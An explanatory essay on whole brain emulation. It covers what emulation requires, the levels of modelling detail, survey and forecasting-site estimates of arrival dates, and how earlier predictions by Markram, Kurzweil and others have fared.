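# When Might Whole Brain Emulation Arrive? Forecasts and the Case for Non-Linear Progress

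## What is a whole brain emulation, and what does it require?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. An emulation would be a computer model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces, at some chosen level of detail, the processes that cause the brain's behaviour. Nobody has yet built one of any animal. The idea has long appeared in science fiction as "uploading". The standard technical account is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It describes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail, then using the scan to build a model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original.

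Seventeen years later, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field across five species: a roundworm, the zebrafish larva, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. They kept the 2008 definitions and estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

Neurons are cells that carry electrical signals along thin branches, mostly as brief pulses called spikes. Where a branch of one neuron meets another neuron, the two often form a synapse, a junction where the first cell releases a chemical that makes the second more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength and change with activity. Learning and memory depend on these changes, which neuroscientists call plasticity.

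A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Nearly all existing connectomes were made with electron microscopy, which shows where neurons connect but reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly one neuron will respond to another.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a contributor to the 2025 report, gives counts of about 140,000 for the fruit fly, 70 million for the mouse and 86 billion for the human. The count rises nearly 500-fold from worm to fly, 500-fold from fly to mouse, and more than 1,200-fold from mouse to human. Researchers have used "whole brain" loosely for models at all these scales, but Zanichelli and colleagues apply it only to a model with at least 90% of the neurons in the real brain.

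### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the workings of another machine. They put the difference from simulation in mathematical form. Suppose a brain has a state *x* that changes from moment to moment by a rule *f*, under inputs *I*, and produces outputs *O* by a rule *g*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

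A second system, with state *X* and rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* = *f* as well, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the outputs match because the inner workings do.

Taken literally, this standard would exclude brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences can grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then do something the original might equally well have done.

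Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions well enough to convince a reader. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, because many different brains could have produced the same pages.

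A "digital twin" is harder to classify. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a plan to build one of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, which it hopes to collect from roughly 100 people over five years. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes scanners that locate activity to about a millimetre and time it to about a millisecond. The plan includes no connectome. By the 2008 definition, the result would be a simulation, because training rewards the model for matching the recordings, regardless of how it works internally.

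Brain recordings are much richer than a diary, however, and a model that fits enough of them might recover some of the mechanism. In a small-scale precedent, Stanford Medicine (2025) reported a twin of the mouse visual cortex that predicted responses to kinds of images absent from its training and could infer anatomical features of individual neurons. The new project's founders go further and hypothesise that non-invasive scans plus behaviour will yield a model as detailed as invasive recordings would allow. Those data may not be enough. One mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex contained about 16,000 neurons, so each point in a millimetre-scale scan blends the activity of thousands of cells, and many different circuits could produce the same blend.

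Researchers use the word "twin" for different kinds of models. A Warwick team, in a review covered in The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, reserves it for a model of one specific living person that is updated with new measurements of that person. Another group, according to The Brighter Side's *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*, made "twins" of 6,986 people, each with only 90 brain regions.

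### Recording, mapping and modelling

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, building an emulation requires three capabilities. Neural recording has to come first because it requires a living animal. Researchers measure the activity of individual neurons while the animal senses and acts, using electrodes or fluorescent indicators viewed under a microscope. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch how the others respond to learn which neurons influence which, because passive recording shows only correlations.

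Mapping a brain destroys it, because researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the software's mistakes.

Modelling combines the two kinds of data. The modeller writes equations for the neurons and synapses and uses the connectome to determine which neurons connect to each other. The recordings supply what the connectome does not determine, such as firing rates and the properties of synapses. The modeller holds back some of the recordings to test whether the model predicts them. The modeller can also connect the model to a simulated body and compare its movements with the animal's. Any failures help the modeller decide what to measure next.

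When one individual is being copied, any information not recorded before the brain's death must come from its structure or from other members of the species. The 2008 roadmap leaned towards using structure. The three capabilities it set out were scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model. It left open how much of a neuron's function a scan could reveal.

Neuroscientists still disagree about whether a preserved brain holds enough information to emulate it. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that a perfectly preserved brain, plus recordings from other animals of its species, could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median rose to 62% if the recordings came from the same animal. The lower figure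 is probably the relevant one for humans, because nobody can record a whole human brain neuron by neuron.

### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail at which a modeller can represent a brain, from coarse to fine, adapting a scheme by John Fiala. Each level from 5 to 10 adds detail to the one before.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Mental functions, brain regions, or the average activity of groups of neurons |
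| 4 | Single neurons as simple units that sum their inputs and spike, with changing synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in separate compartments of each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
| 8–10 | The assembly, location and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

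Simulating a brain in finer detail takes more computing power and far more data, while a coarser simulation takes more understanding, because a modeller must know what a brain region computes before writing a program that does the same. Much of the appeal of emulation is that it avoids the need for this understanding. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a modeller with a full inventory of the brain's parts, and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, could emulate a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence.

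Emulation works only if there is some level below which the details stop mattering, a condition physicists call scale separation. In a laser, for example, one can predict how the light builds up without following every atom. Turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because its small eddies keep altering the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that emulation would be infeasible if brains resembled turbulent fluid at every level.

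Nobody yet knows which level suffices. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6, two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would need level 8 or 9. The much larger survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did not settle the matter. About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular detail. Yet when asked what must be measured to read a memory out of a preserved brain, a majority included the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the question as strictly empirical. They would answer it by collecting as much data as possible from the same individual worms, flies and fish larvae, and determining which details a model can omit.

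### Four targets

Forecasts of "the first whole brain emulation" can refer to at least four things: a model that runs, one that behaves correctly for minutes, one that also learns, and one that preserves a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria distinguish between brain-like activity, the full behaviour and learning of a species, and the memories of an individual, but public discussion tends to treat them as the same.

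A running model already exists at human scale. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, as Asimov Press recounts. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed, so it took about ten hours to run. The model averaged 600 synapses per neuron, a tenth to a fifth of the real number, and the team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses. Both are achievements in supercomputing that don't depend on the wiring being accurate.

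Reproducing correct behaviour over a few minutes is harder, and a video can make it seem that a model has done so. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released footage of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom, and ate. Its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes a more modest claim. A model of about 140,000 simple neurons, wired according to the fly connectome, exchanges signals with a virtual body every 15 milliseconds. A handful of its neurons issue commands such as "forward" or "turn", and separate controllers, which had learned to imitate real flies, move the legs. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* objects that a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.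 Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, likewise warns that a capable body model can hide the faults of the brain model driving it. A convincing test would have to compare activity inside the model with activity inside real flies.

Eon Systems also reports that plasticity and learning are largely missing from its fly. A model with fixed synapses might pass a test lasting several minutes but have no memory of it the next day. To learn as an animal does, a model needs the rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear. A connectome records the brain's wiring at a single moment, so researchers must discover those rules through other experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years.

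To preserve a particular person, the model must also have that person's own wiring. An emulation of a generic human could tolerate many mistakes in the map as long as the result was a working human brain. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that synapses missed in the reconstruction could erase or distort memories, leaving the emulated person with a form of amnesia. A copy could also, in principle, keep every old memory but be unable to form new ones. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside the philosophical question of whether even a perfect copy would be the same person.

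The choice among these targets can change the date by decades. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked for the year of an emulation whose behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based", and the median answers were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. For a human-scale model that only has to run, the date was 2024, a century earlier. The Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, while the survey's median for the worm is about two decades away. "Brain function" is a much looser standard than indistinguishable behaviour, which probably explains part of that gap. Definitions cannot explain all the disagreement, because the Asimov Press essay also requires indistinguishable behaviour and its author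 expects a human emulation within the next few decades.

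## What dates do experts and forecasters give?

Published dates for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to about 2125. The earliest comes from Max Schons, who led the 2025 review of the field, and the latest from the 2024 survey of neuroscientists. Volunteers on a forecasting website predict 2073. These dates are all people's judgements, unlike company targets or the output of a computer model such as Sandberg's.

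### The neuroscientist survey

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues sent their questionnaire to two groups between August and October 2024. One group had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The other had abstracts at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, between 2022 and 2024. They offered the engram group $75 and the COSYNE group $20 for about 20 minutes' work. Some of the COSYNE group were offered no payment, and they were noticeably less likely to reply.

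Even with payment, only 33 of the 273 specialists who could be reached (12.1%) and 279 of the 3,830 conference-goers (7.3%) responded. Only 230 of these 312 people finished the survey, and the questions on emulation came near the end, so the dates probably come from fewer than 312 answers.

The survey held emulations to a strict standard: behaviour indistinguishable from that of the original brain. For the worm, the mouse and the human, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation of at least one individual would have existed. The median answers were:

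- 2035, 2045 and 2055 for the worm
- 2045, 2065 and 2095 for the mouse
- 2075, 2125 and 2200 for the human

These ranges show how unsure a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed with one another, which could be much more.

The human date is also imprecise because respondents had to round their answers to the nearest option on a list. The options ran every ten years from 2025 to 2095, followed by 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Anyone whose real answer lay between 2110 and about 2137 would have picked 2125, so the median covers a range of nearly three decades. If enough respondents had chosen earlier dates, the median would have dropped straight to 2095. The 90% year is even less precise, because 2200 had to cover every date from 2175 onwards. The worm and mouse medians fall where the options are ten years apart, so rounding shifts them by only about five years either way.

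The same respondents gave estimates of 40% and 62% for whether a preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation, but these estimates aren't tied to a date. Multiplying them by the probabilities for particular years would be a mistake, because a respondent who gives a 50% chance of a human emulation by 2125 has already allowed for the possibility that emulation is impossible. Multiplying by 40% would count that doubt twice.

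The two sets of answers are not very consistent, though. The median respondent was 90% confident of a mouse emulation by 2095. Yet the median estimate of the chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memories was only 62%, even with recordings from the same animal. Medians of separate questions can come from different people, so they need not agree. It is also plausible that many respondents dropped the requirement for memories when giving dates, and pictured a model of a generic mouse. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention that some respondents commented on the ambiguity of the word "emulation". If respondents did relax the definition, 2125 may be their date for something less than a copy of a particular person.

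### The Metaculus forecast

Metaculus is a website where volunteers publish probability forecasts and can revise them later. In October and November 2025, its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had 173 forecasters, whose combined median was November 2073. Together, they put a quarter of their probability before January 2042 and another quarter after 2207.

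The Metaculus forecasters' predictions covered a wider range of dates than the neuroscientists', both earlier and later. The median neuroscientist gave emulation a 10% chance of arriving by 2075, while the Metaculus forecasters gave it more than 50%. For 2200, the median neuroscientist's estimate was 90% and the Metaculus forecasters' was about 75%. Pooling may explain some of the wider range, because a combined forecast includes both people who expect emulation soon and people who expect it never to arrive, whereas the survey's medians describe one typical person.

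A forecast like this depends heavily on what counts as success. A related Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), requires a "viable" emulated human, meaning one that is functioning, lasting and sane, produced by direct simulation of the connectome. If forecasters applied this standard to the arrival question, they would rule out the human-scale simulation of 2024 and any model that ran for only a few minutes, but they would not require the emulation to have a particular person's memories.

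The 434 forecasters on that related question gave a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. If the people forecasting the arrival date agree, nearly all of the probability they give to emulation arriving before 2042 depends on AGI coming first.

The 2073 figure warrants caution. Only 173 people have answered the question since it opened in 2019, so a few active forecasters could move it. On a companion question with about 50 forecasters, Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019), the median forecast for the number of people uploaded in the busiest five years has been about 177,000, 94,000 and 75,000 at different times. The arrival question also stays open until the end of 2100 and is scheduled to resolve in 2300, so most forecasters will never learn how accurate they were unless emulation comes early.

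### Schons's estimate

In the Asimov Press essay of January 2026, Schons starts with brains of fewer than a million neurons, such as those of the fruit fly and the zebrafish larva. He thinks researchers could build an accurate, well-validated emulation of one in three to eight years, or between 2029 and 2034. He bases this on dozens of conversations with experts and on what he calls guesses informed by trends in the technology. It would cost about $100 million, which he would spend on recording and mapping many whole brains in a single industrial pipeline.

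If that project succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic, and his error bars allow only for later dates. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which extends his human estimate to the late 2090s.

Schons's date of the late 2040s is not a median forecast. He gives no probability that the small-brain project will succeed, or that the mouse would follow on time. If each of the three projects had an 80% chance of finishing on schedule once the previous one had done so, and later projects could not make up lost time, the chance of a human emulation by the late 2040s would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With 60% at each stage, it would be about 22%. Anyone who treats his date as an even bet is assuming roughly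 an 80% chance at each stage.

Schons's route to the human brain also relies on a method that nobody has yet shown to work at that scale. He does not expect researchers to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the near term, and Zanichelli and colleagues agree that physical limits will make this extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Modellers would instead have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, an approach that Schons calls speculative and says surprisingly few people have explored. The small-brain project would test this approach, because researchers can compare the inferred activity with recordings in a fly or fish.

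He does not assume that AI will make up for delays, because much of the work involves handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can be done. He expects the first emulations to be generic rather than copies of particular people, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many individuals.

### Two research institutes

The Allen Institute, a medical research organisation in Seattle, published an article with a similar outlook in May 2026. It estimated three to eight years for zebrafish and fruit flies, and "a few decades" for humans. The article adds little independent evidence because it draws on the 2025 report, which Anton Arkhipov, an investigator at the institute, wrote with Schons and others.

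The article goes further in one respect, stating that scientists now regard human emulation as a matter of when, not if. The survey partly supports that claim. At least half of the neuroscientists who answered were at least 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200, but about one in ten gave it less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

Six researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute were more guarded, and none gave a date for emulating a human brain in the institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* Ila Fiete, who directs a centre for computational neuroscience there, thinks transferring a mind could be possible. She sees the challenge as extending models from a few well-understood circuits to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how to do it with present knowledge, but doesn't rule it out. Jeffrey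 Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for brain mapping, points out that scientists have not agreed on how good an emulation would need to be.

These researchers were answering a question about consciousness, which is harder than one about behaviour, so their caution doesn't necessarily imply a later date for emulation. The article's one relevant estimate is that a complete map of the mouse brain is another 10 to 15 years away. Counting from 2026, the map would arrive between 2036 and 2041, which would leave little or no time to turn it into a working mouse emulation by the end of the 2030s. Schons's schedule requires the map sooner, and he thinks recent advances could deliver it in about five years.

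| Target | Date | Spread | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2045 | 2035–2055 (10% to 90% confidence) | Neuroscientists, in Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues |
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | 2029–2034 | None beyond the range itself | Schons, in Asimov Press; also Allen Institute |
| Mouse | 2065 | 2045–2095 (10% to 90%) | Neuroscientists, in Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues |
| Mouse | 2030s, if a smaller brain succeeds | Ten years later | Schons, in Asimov Press |
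| Mouse, connectome only | 10 to 15 years away | None beyond the range itself | Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute |
| Human | About 2125 | 2075–2200 (10% to 90%) | Neuroscientists, in Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues |
| Human | November 2073 | 2042–2207 (25% to 75%) | 173 forecasters on Metaculus |
| Human | Late 2040s, if smaller brains succeed | 20 to 50 years later | Schons, in Asimov Press |
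| Human | "A few decades" away | None | Allen Institute |

### Why the dates differ

Schons's date for a human emulation is about 75 years earlier than the neuroscientists' median. Much of that gap arises because his estimate is optimistic and conditional, while theirs is unconditional. Adding Schons's full 50 years of delay moves his date to the late 2090s, a little over a decade before the earliest year that a respondent would have rounded to 2125.

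Different definitions might explain the rest. The survey's wording suggests a copy of one individual, memories included, whereas Schons has a generic brain in mind. The 2025 report he led, by Zanichelli and colleagues, defines a "minimal brain emulation" by what the model includes, such as wiring, cell types, plasticity and chemical signalling. They add that a model could meet these criteria without being accurate. Such a model would count as an emulation under their definition but fail the neuroscientists' test.

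But the neuroscientists expect to wait roughly four to five times as long as Schons does, for small animals as well as for humans. Counting from 2024, the median neuroscientist expected to wait 21 years for the worm, 41 for the mouse and 101 for the human. Counting from 2026, the middle of Schons's ranges gives waits of about 5½ years for a fly or fish, 9 for the mouse and 22 for the human. The gap grows in years but hardly changes in proportion. If personal memories were the main reason for the neuroscientists' later dates, one would expect the two sides to be fairly close on small animals and far apart on humans.

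The comparison is rough, partly because the forecasts cover different small animals. Schons considers the worm harder to record than its 302 neurons suggest, since its head swings too quickly for current methods to follow. Even so, the gap seems to reflect a general disagreement about the pace of the field more than a particular doubt about human memory. The early 2030s should therefore be informative, because Schons expects a fly or fish emulation by 2034, while the median neuroscientist was only 10% confident of even a worm emulation by 2035.

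Expertise could explain a difference in pace, but it is hard to say whose expertise counts. Schons and his colleagues spent more than 3,500 hours on their research and spoke to over 50 researchers. The survey's respondents answered 28 questions in about 20 minutes, and most had probably never estimated the cost of a brain-mapping project. But people who know a project's steps in detail can still underestimate how many will go wrong. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that background and expertise made no notable difference among the survey's respondents, except that those who knew more about memory were slightly more doubtful about emulating a preserved brain without recordings from it.

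The neuroscientists also answered before Google Research released PATHFINDER, the neuron-tracing software that helped change Schons's mind about brain emulation, an idea he had found absurd as recently as 2023. Some respondents might give earlier dates today, though the Metaculus median was still 2073 about five months after the software came out.

Schons's sources are probably biased towards early dates, because few people work on emulation and those who choose to do so presumably think it feasible. Davy Deng, one of the McGovern researchers, says that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole brain emulation, while people in Boston give him suspicious looks. The survey was less exposed to this selection bias because its invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. Sceptics could still have quit when they reached the questions about uploading, and about a quarter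 of those who started did not finish.

One of the people who ran the survey works for a foundation that promotes biostasis, the preservation of people after death in the hope of reviving them, and Gizmodo notes that the lead author has written a book arguing for the abolition of death. If these commitments influenced the results, they most likely made the dates earlier, but the survey's dates are still the latest of all.

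In a second survey, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) questioned 22 people who work in biostasis, a group they acknowledged was likely to be optimistic. The respondents considered emulation the revival method most likely to arrive first. Their answers were not very far from the neuroscientists' on one scientific question, with 81% agreeing that long-term memory consists mainly of connections and synaptic strengths, compared with 70.5% of the neuroscientists.

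Funding may matter more than any of this for the human date. Schons assumes that somebody provides $100 million, then $1 billion, then tens of billions. By comparison, the project that recorded and scanned a single zebrafish larva has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion with present equipment, which is more than his budget for the entire emulation, so his date requires mapping costs to keep falling. The neuroscientists had to say when an emulation would exist, so their answers should include the chance that nobody funds it. A neuroscientist could accept every technical step in Schons's plan and still answer 2125 because they doubt that any government or company will spend that much.

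## How have earlier forecasts turned out?

Several people have predicted a year by which a working brain emulation would exist. Every prediction whose year has passed was wrong. Forecasts of computing power have been much more accurate.

### A human brain in ten years

The best-known failed forecast came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain and eventually a human one. He was cautious at first, and in 2006 thought the project was "probably going to outlive all of us", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*.

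Three years later, Markram made a much bolder forecast. On 22 July 2009, he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years". In *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, the BBC's technology reporter, Fildes, took him to mean a detailed, functional brain. Markram added that if he succeeded, he would send a hologram to give a TED talk. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) pointed out that neither the brain nor the hologram had appeared ten years later.

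By then Markram had a second deadline. In January 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project for one of two grants of about a billion euros. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* noted at the time that he had been promising a simulation within a decade "for years". In the project's first year he again promised a simulation within a decade, this time of the human brain at the level of cells. The project ended in September 2023 without producing that simulation.

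Fudan University's 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons probably wouldn't meet Markram's own standards, though a lenient judge might count it as fulfilling his forecast five years after his first deadline. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* recounts that when IBM's Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation of a cat's brain in November 2009, Markram wrote to the company calling the work a "hoax" and a "scam". The Fudan team estimated its model's wiring from an MRI scan, so it is hard to see how he could accept that model and reject Modha's.

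Blue Brain did produce partial models of the rat brain. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, cites one with 4.2 million neurons, or about 2% of a rat's total by his counts. Its builders had to make assumptions about the wiring, because the largest piece of rodent brain anyone has imaged in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre.

The Human Brain Project involved about 500 scientists and received €607 million of the €1 billion its funders had promised. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* lists the results, including an atlas of around 200 brain regions and a model of part of the hippocampus with 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. The scientists also built models of individual patients' brains, which surgeons are testing in a 356-person trial as a way to find where epileptic seizures start. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist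 in the project, complained that he could see only "bits of the brain".

Whether the project itself failed depends on which goal it is judged by. In a 2012 summary, reprinted in the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, its members wrote of laying "the technical foundations" for a new kind of brain research and didn't mention simulating a whole brain. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) is accordingly favourable, and credits the project with a new paradigm of digital neuroscience. On that reading, Markram alone made the promise that was broken.

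The Human Brain Project was also a poor test of Markram's plan. In 2014 he and two other executives cut much of its research on cognition, which drove out 18 laboratories and prompted a protest letter from more than 150 scientists. The board disbanded the executive committee in February 2015, so other people ran the project for most of its ten years. But Blue Brain was Markram's own project, and it got no further than simulating part of a rat's brain.

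### Hardware

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom projected when computers would be powerful enough to run a human brain in real time at each level of detail. They calculated the required speed in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second, by multiplying the number of parts in the model by the operations each part needs per time step and the number of time steps per second. They then estimated when a given sum of money would buy a machine that fast if past trends continued.

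The forecast used two trends in the computing performance that a dollar buys, which had been growing tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. At these rates, a tenfold error in the estimate of the computing power needed to emulate a brain moves the predicted date by only about five years. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million brings the date forward by 11 years on the faster trend and 19 on the slower.

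| Level of detail | FLOPS needed | Year for $1 million (faster to slower trend) | Year for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 | 1997–2004 |
| 4: simple spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 | 2008–2023 |
| 5: compartments and ion channels | 10²² | 2033–2068 | 2022–2049 |
| 6: metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 | 2033–2068 |
| 7: proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 | 2037–2074 |
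| 8: states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 | 2041–2081 |
| 9: locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 2063–2119 | 2052–2100 |
| 10: single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 | 2100–2182 |

The slower trend has held up well. It implied that $1 billion would buy 10¹⁸ FLOPS by about 2023. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached that speed in 2022 and reportedly cost about $600 million.

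The faster trend was too optimistic from the start. It implied that $1 million would buy 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed to Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that passed that speed in May 2008, but it cost roughly $100 million. The trend also implied that $1 billion would buy 10²² FLOPS by 2022, nearly ten thousand times Frontier's speed.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded from these figures that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough, and that emulation of simple mammals should be possible one or two decades earlier. On the trend that has held up, a billion-dollar machine for level 5 would arrive in about 2049, so the hardware is still just about on schedule.

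Raw speed may be the wrong thing to measure, though. According to Schons, the Fudan simulation ran far below real time because of the connections between its processors, which a count of FLOPS doesn't measure.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also did fairly well on hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he estimated that emulating human intelligence would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010 and machines the size of a personal computer by 2020. The fastest supercomputer reached it in 2011, a year late. The second prediction was further off. A top consumer graphics card in 2020 performed about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations per second at standard precision, nearly 300 times too few.

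### Brain models

Kurzweil's predictions about the models themselves were wrong. He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a detailed understanding of how every region of the human brain works by 2025. On the website for the book, he called the mid-2020s a conservative date for models of the whole brain. As of October 2025, Schons counted complete wiring diagrams for only nine worms and two fruit flies. Researchers had recorded the activity of about 2% of a mouse's neurons and practically none of a human's.

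He also expected computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s, with the help of those brain models. Language models now outperform people at many cognitive tasks, but their developers trained them on text, without modelling a brain. Kurzweil's relatively good record on AI is therefore little reason to trust his dates for emulation.

The worm is a clearer test because simulating its 302 neurons takes very little computing power. A commenter on LessWrong estimated that it would take about 3 billion operations per second. A small circuit board can now perform tens of thousands of times as many.

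In 2011 David Dalrymple, then a graduate student in Boston, expected to finish emulating the worm's nervous system in two or three years. He thought the connectome was of little use by itself, like a circuit diagram with the component symbols removed. He planned to stimulate individual neurons with light in living worms, thousands of times, and record the responses.

When another reader pressed him for numbers, Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and 99.8% by 1 January 2020. He admitted he was probably underestimating the work, as planners tend to, but didn't lower the figures. A 99.8% chance means odds of about 500 to 1, and someone promptly asked to bet against him. He left the project in 2012, and simulating the worm was still an open problem when Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode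 Brains* (2025) appeared.

Lack of money was part of the reason. Dalrymple later wrote that with $1 million in seed funding he wouldn't have had to cancel when he did, according to the LessWrong post *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*. The Human Brain Project received several hundred times that sum. The reader who estimated the worm's computing needs argued that a missed deadline is little evidence of difficulty when hardly anyone was paid to meet it. He said that if a poorly funded laboratory had promised in 1970 to land a rocket on its tail by 1980, its failure would not have meant that the feat was centuries away.

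The argument is fair. With the million dollars, Dalrymple might have had his data years earlier, but he probably still wouldn't have emulated the worm by 2014. Another group has since stimulated worm neurons with light and measured the responses across 10,438 pairs of them, much as he proposed, and there is still no complete emulation.

### Predictions still pending

The two nearest deadlines fall in 2028. In May 2023, Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, spoke about the possibility of uploading a human brain within five years. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises the talk. McIntyre thought a team could scan every synapse within a year for less than $100 million, starting with simpler brains. He also thought transformers, the kind of network behind language models, could learn to interpret the scans.

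This will almost certainly fail. About a year and a half remains, and nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain. McIntyre's budget is a thousandth of what Schons thinks the first human connectome would cost with current equipment.

Eon Systems, the startup behind the virtual fly, aims to emulate a mouse brain by about March 2028, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Whether it succeeds may depend on what it counts as an emulation. Running a model with 70 million neurons would not be a major achievement, since the Fudan model had over a thousand times as many. An accurate model would need wiring data that won't exist by then if the McGovern researchers are right that a mouse connectome is 10 to 15 years away.

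Other dates are further off. In 2005 Kurzweil expected that microscopic robots able to scan the brain from inside would be available by the late 2020s, and that people could use them to upload themselves by the end of the 2030s. In his 2024 book he expects such robots to copy the contents of a living brain in the early 2040s, according to Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Fortune's *This is what the world will look like in 2045* (2013) describes the 2045 Initiative, which the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov named after his deadline for uploading minds.

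Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) made the most careful case for a particular date in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, which asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063. As the 2008 roadmap had, they examined scanning the brain, turning the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and its surroundings. They were least sure whether engineers could build minuscule probes to collect data from neurons in a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They drew four scenarios from these uncertainties and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation arrives and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

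Progress on recording has since made the first of those uncertainties look worse. Schons thinks recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. If he is right, a human emulation by 2063 would have to be built without such recordings.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
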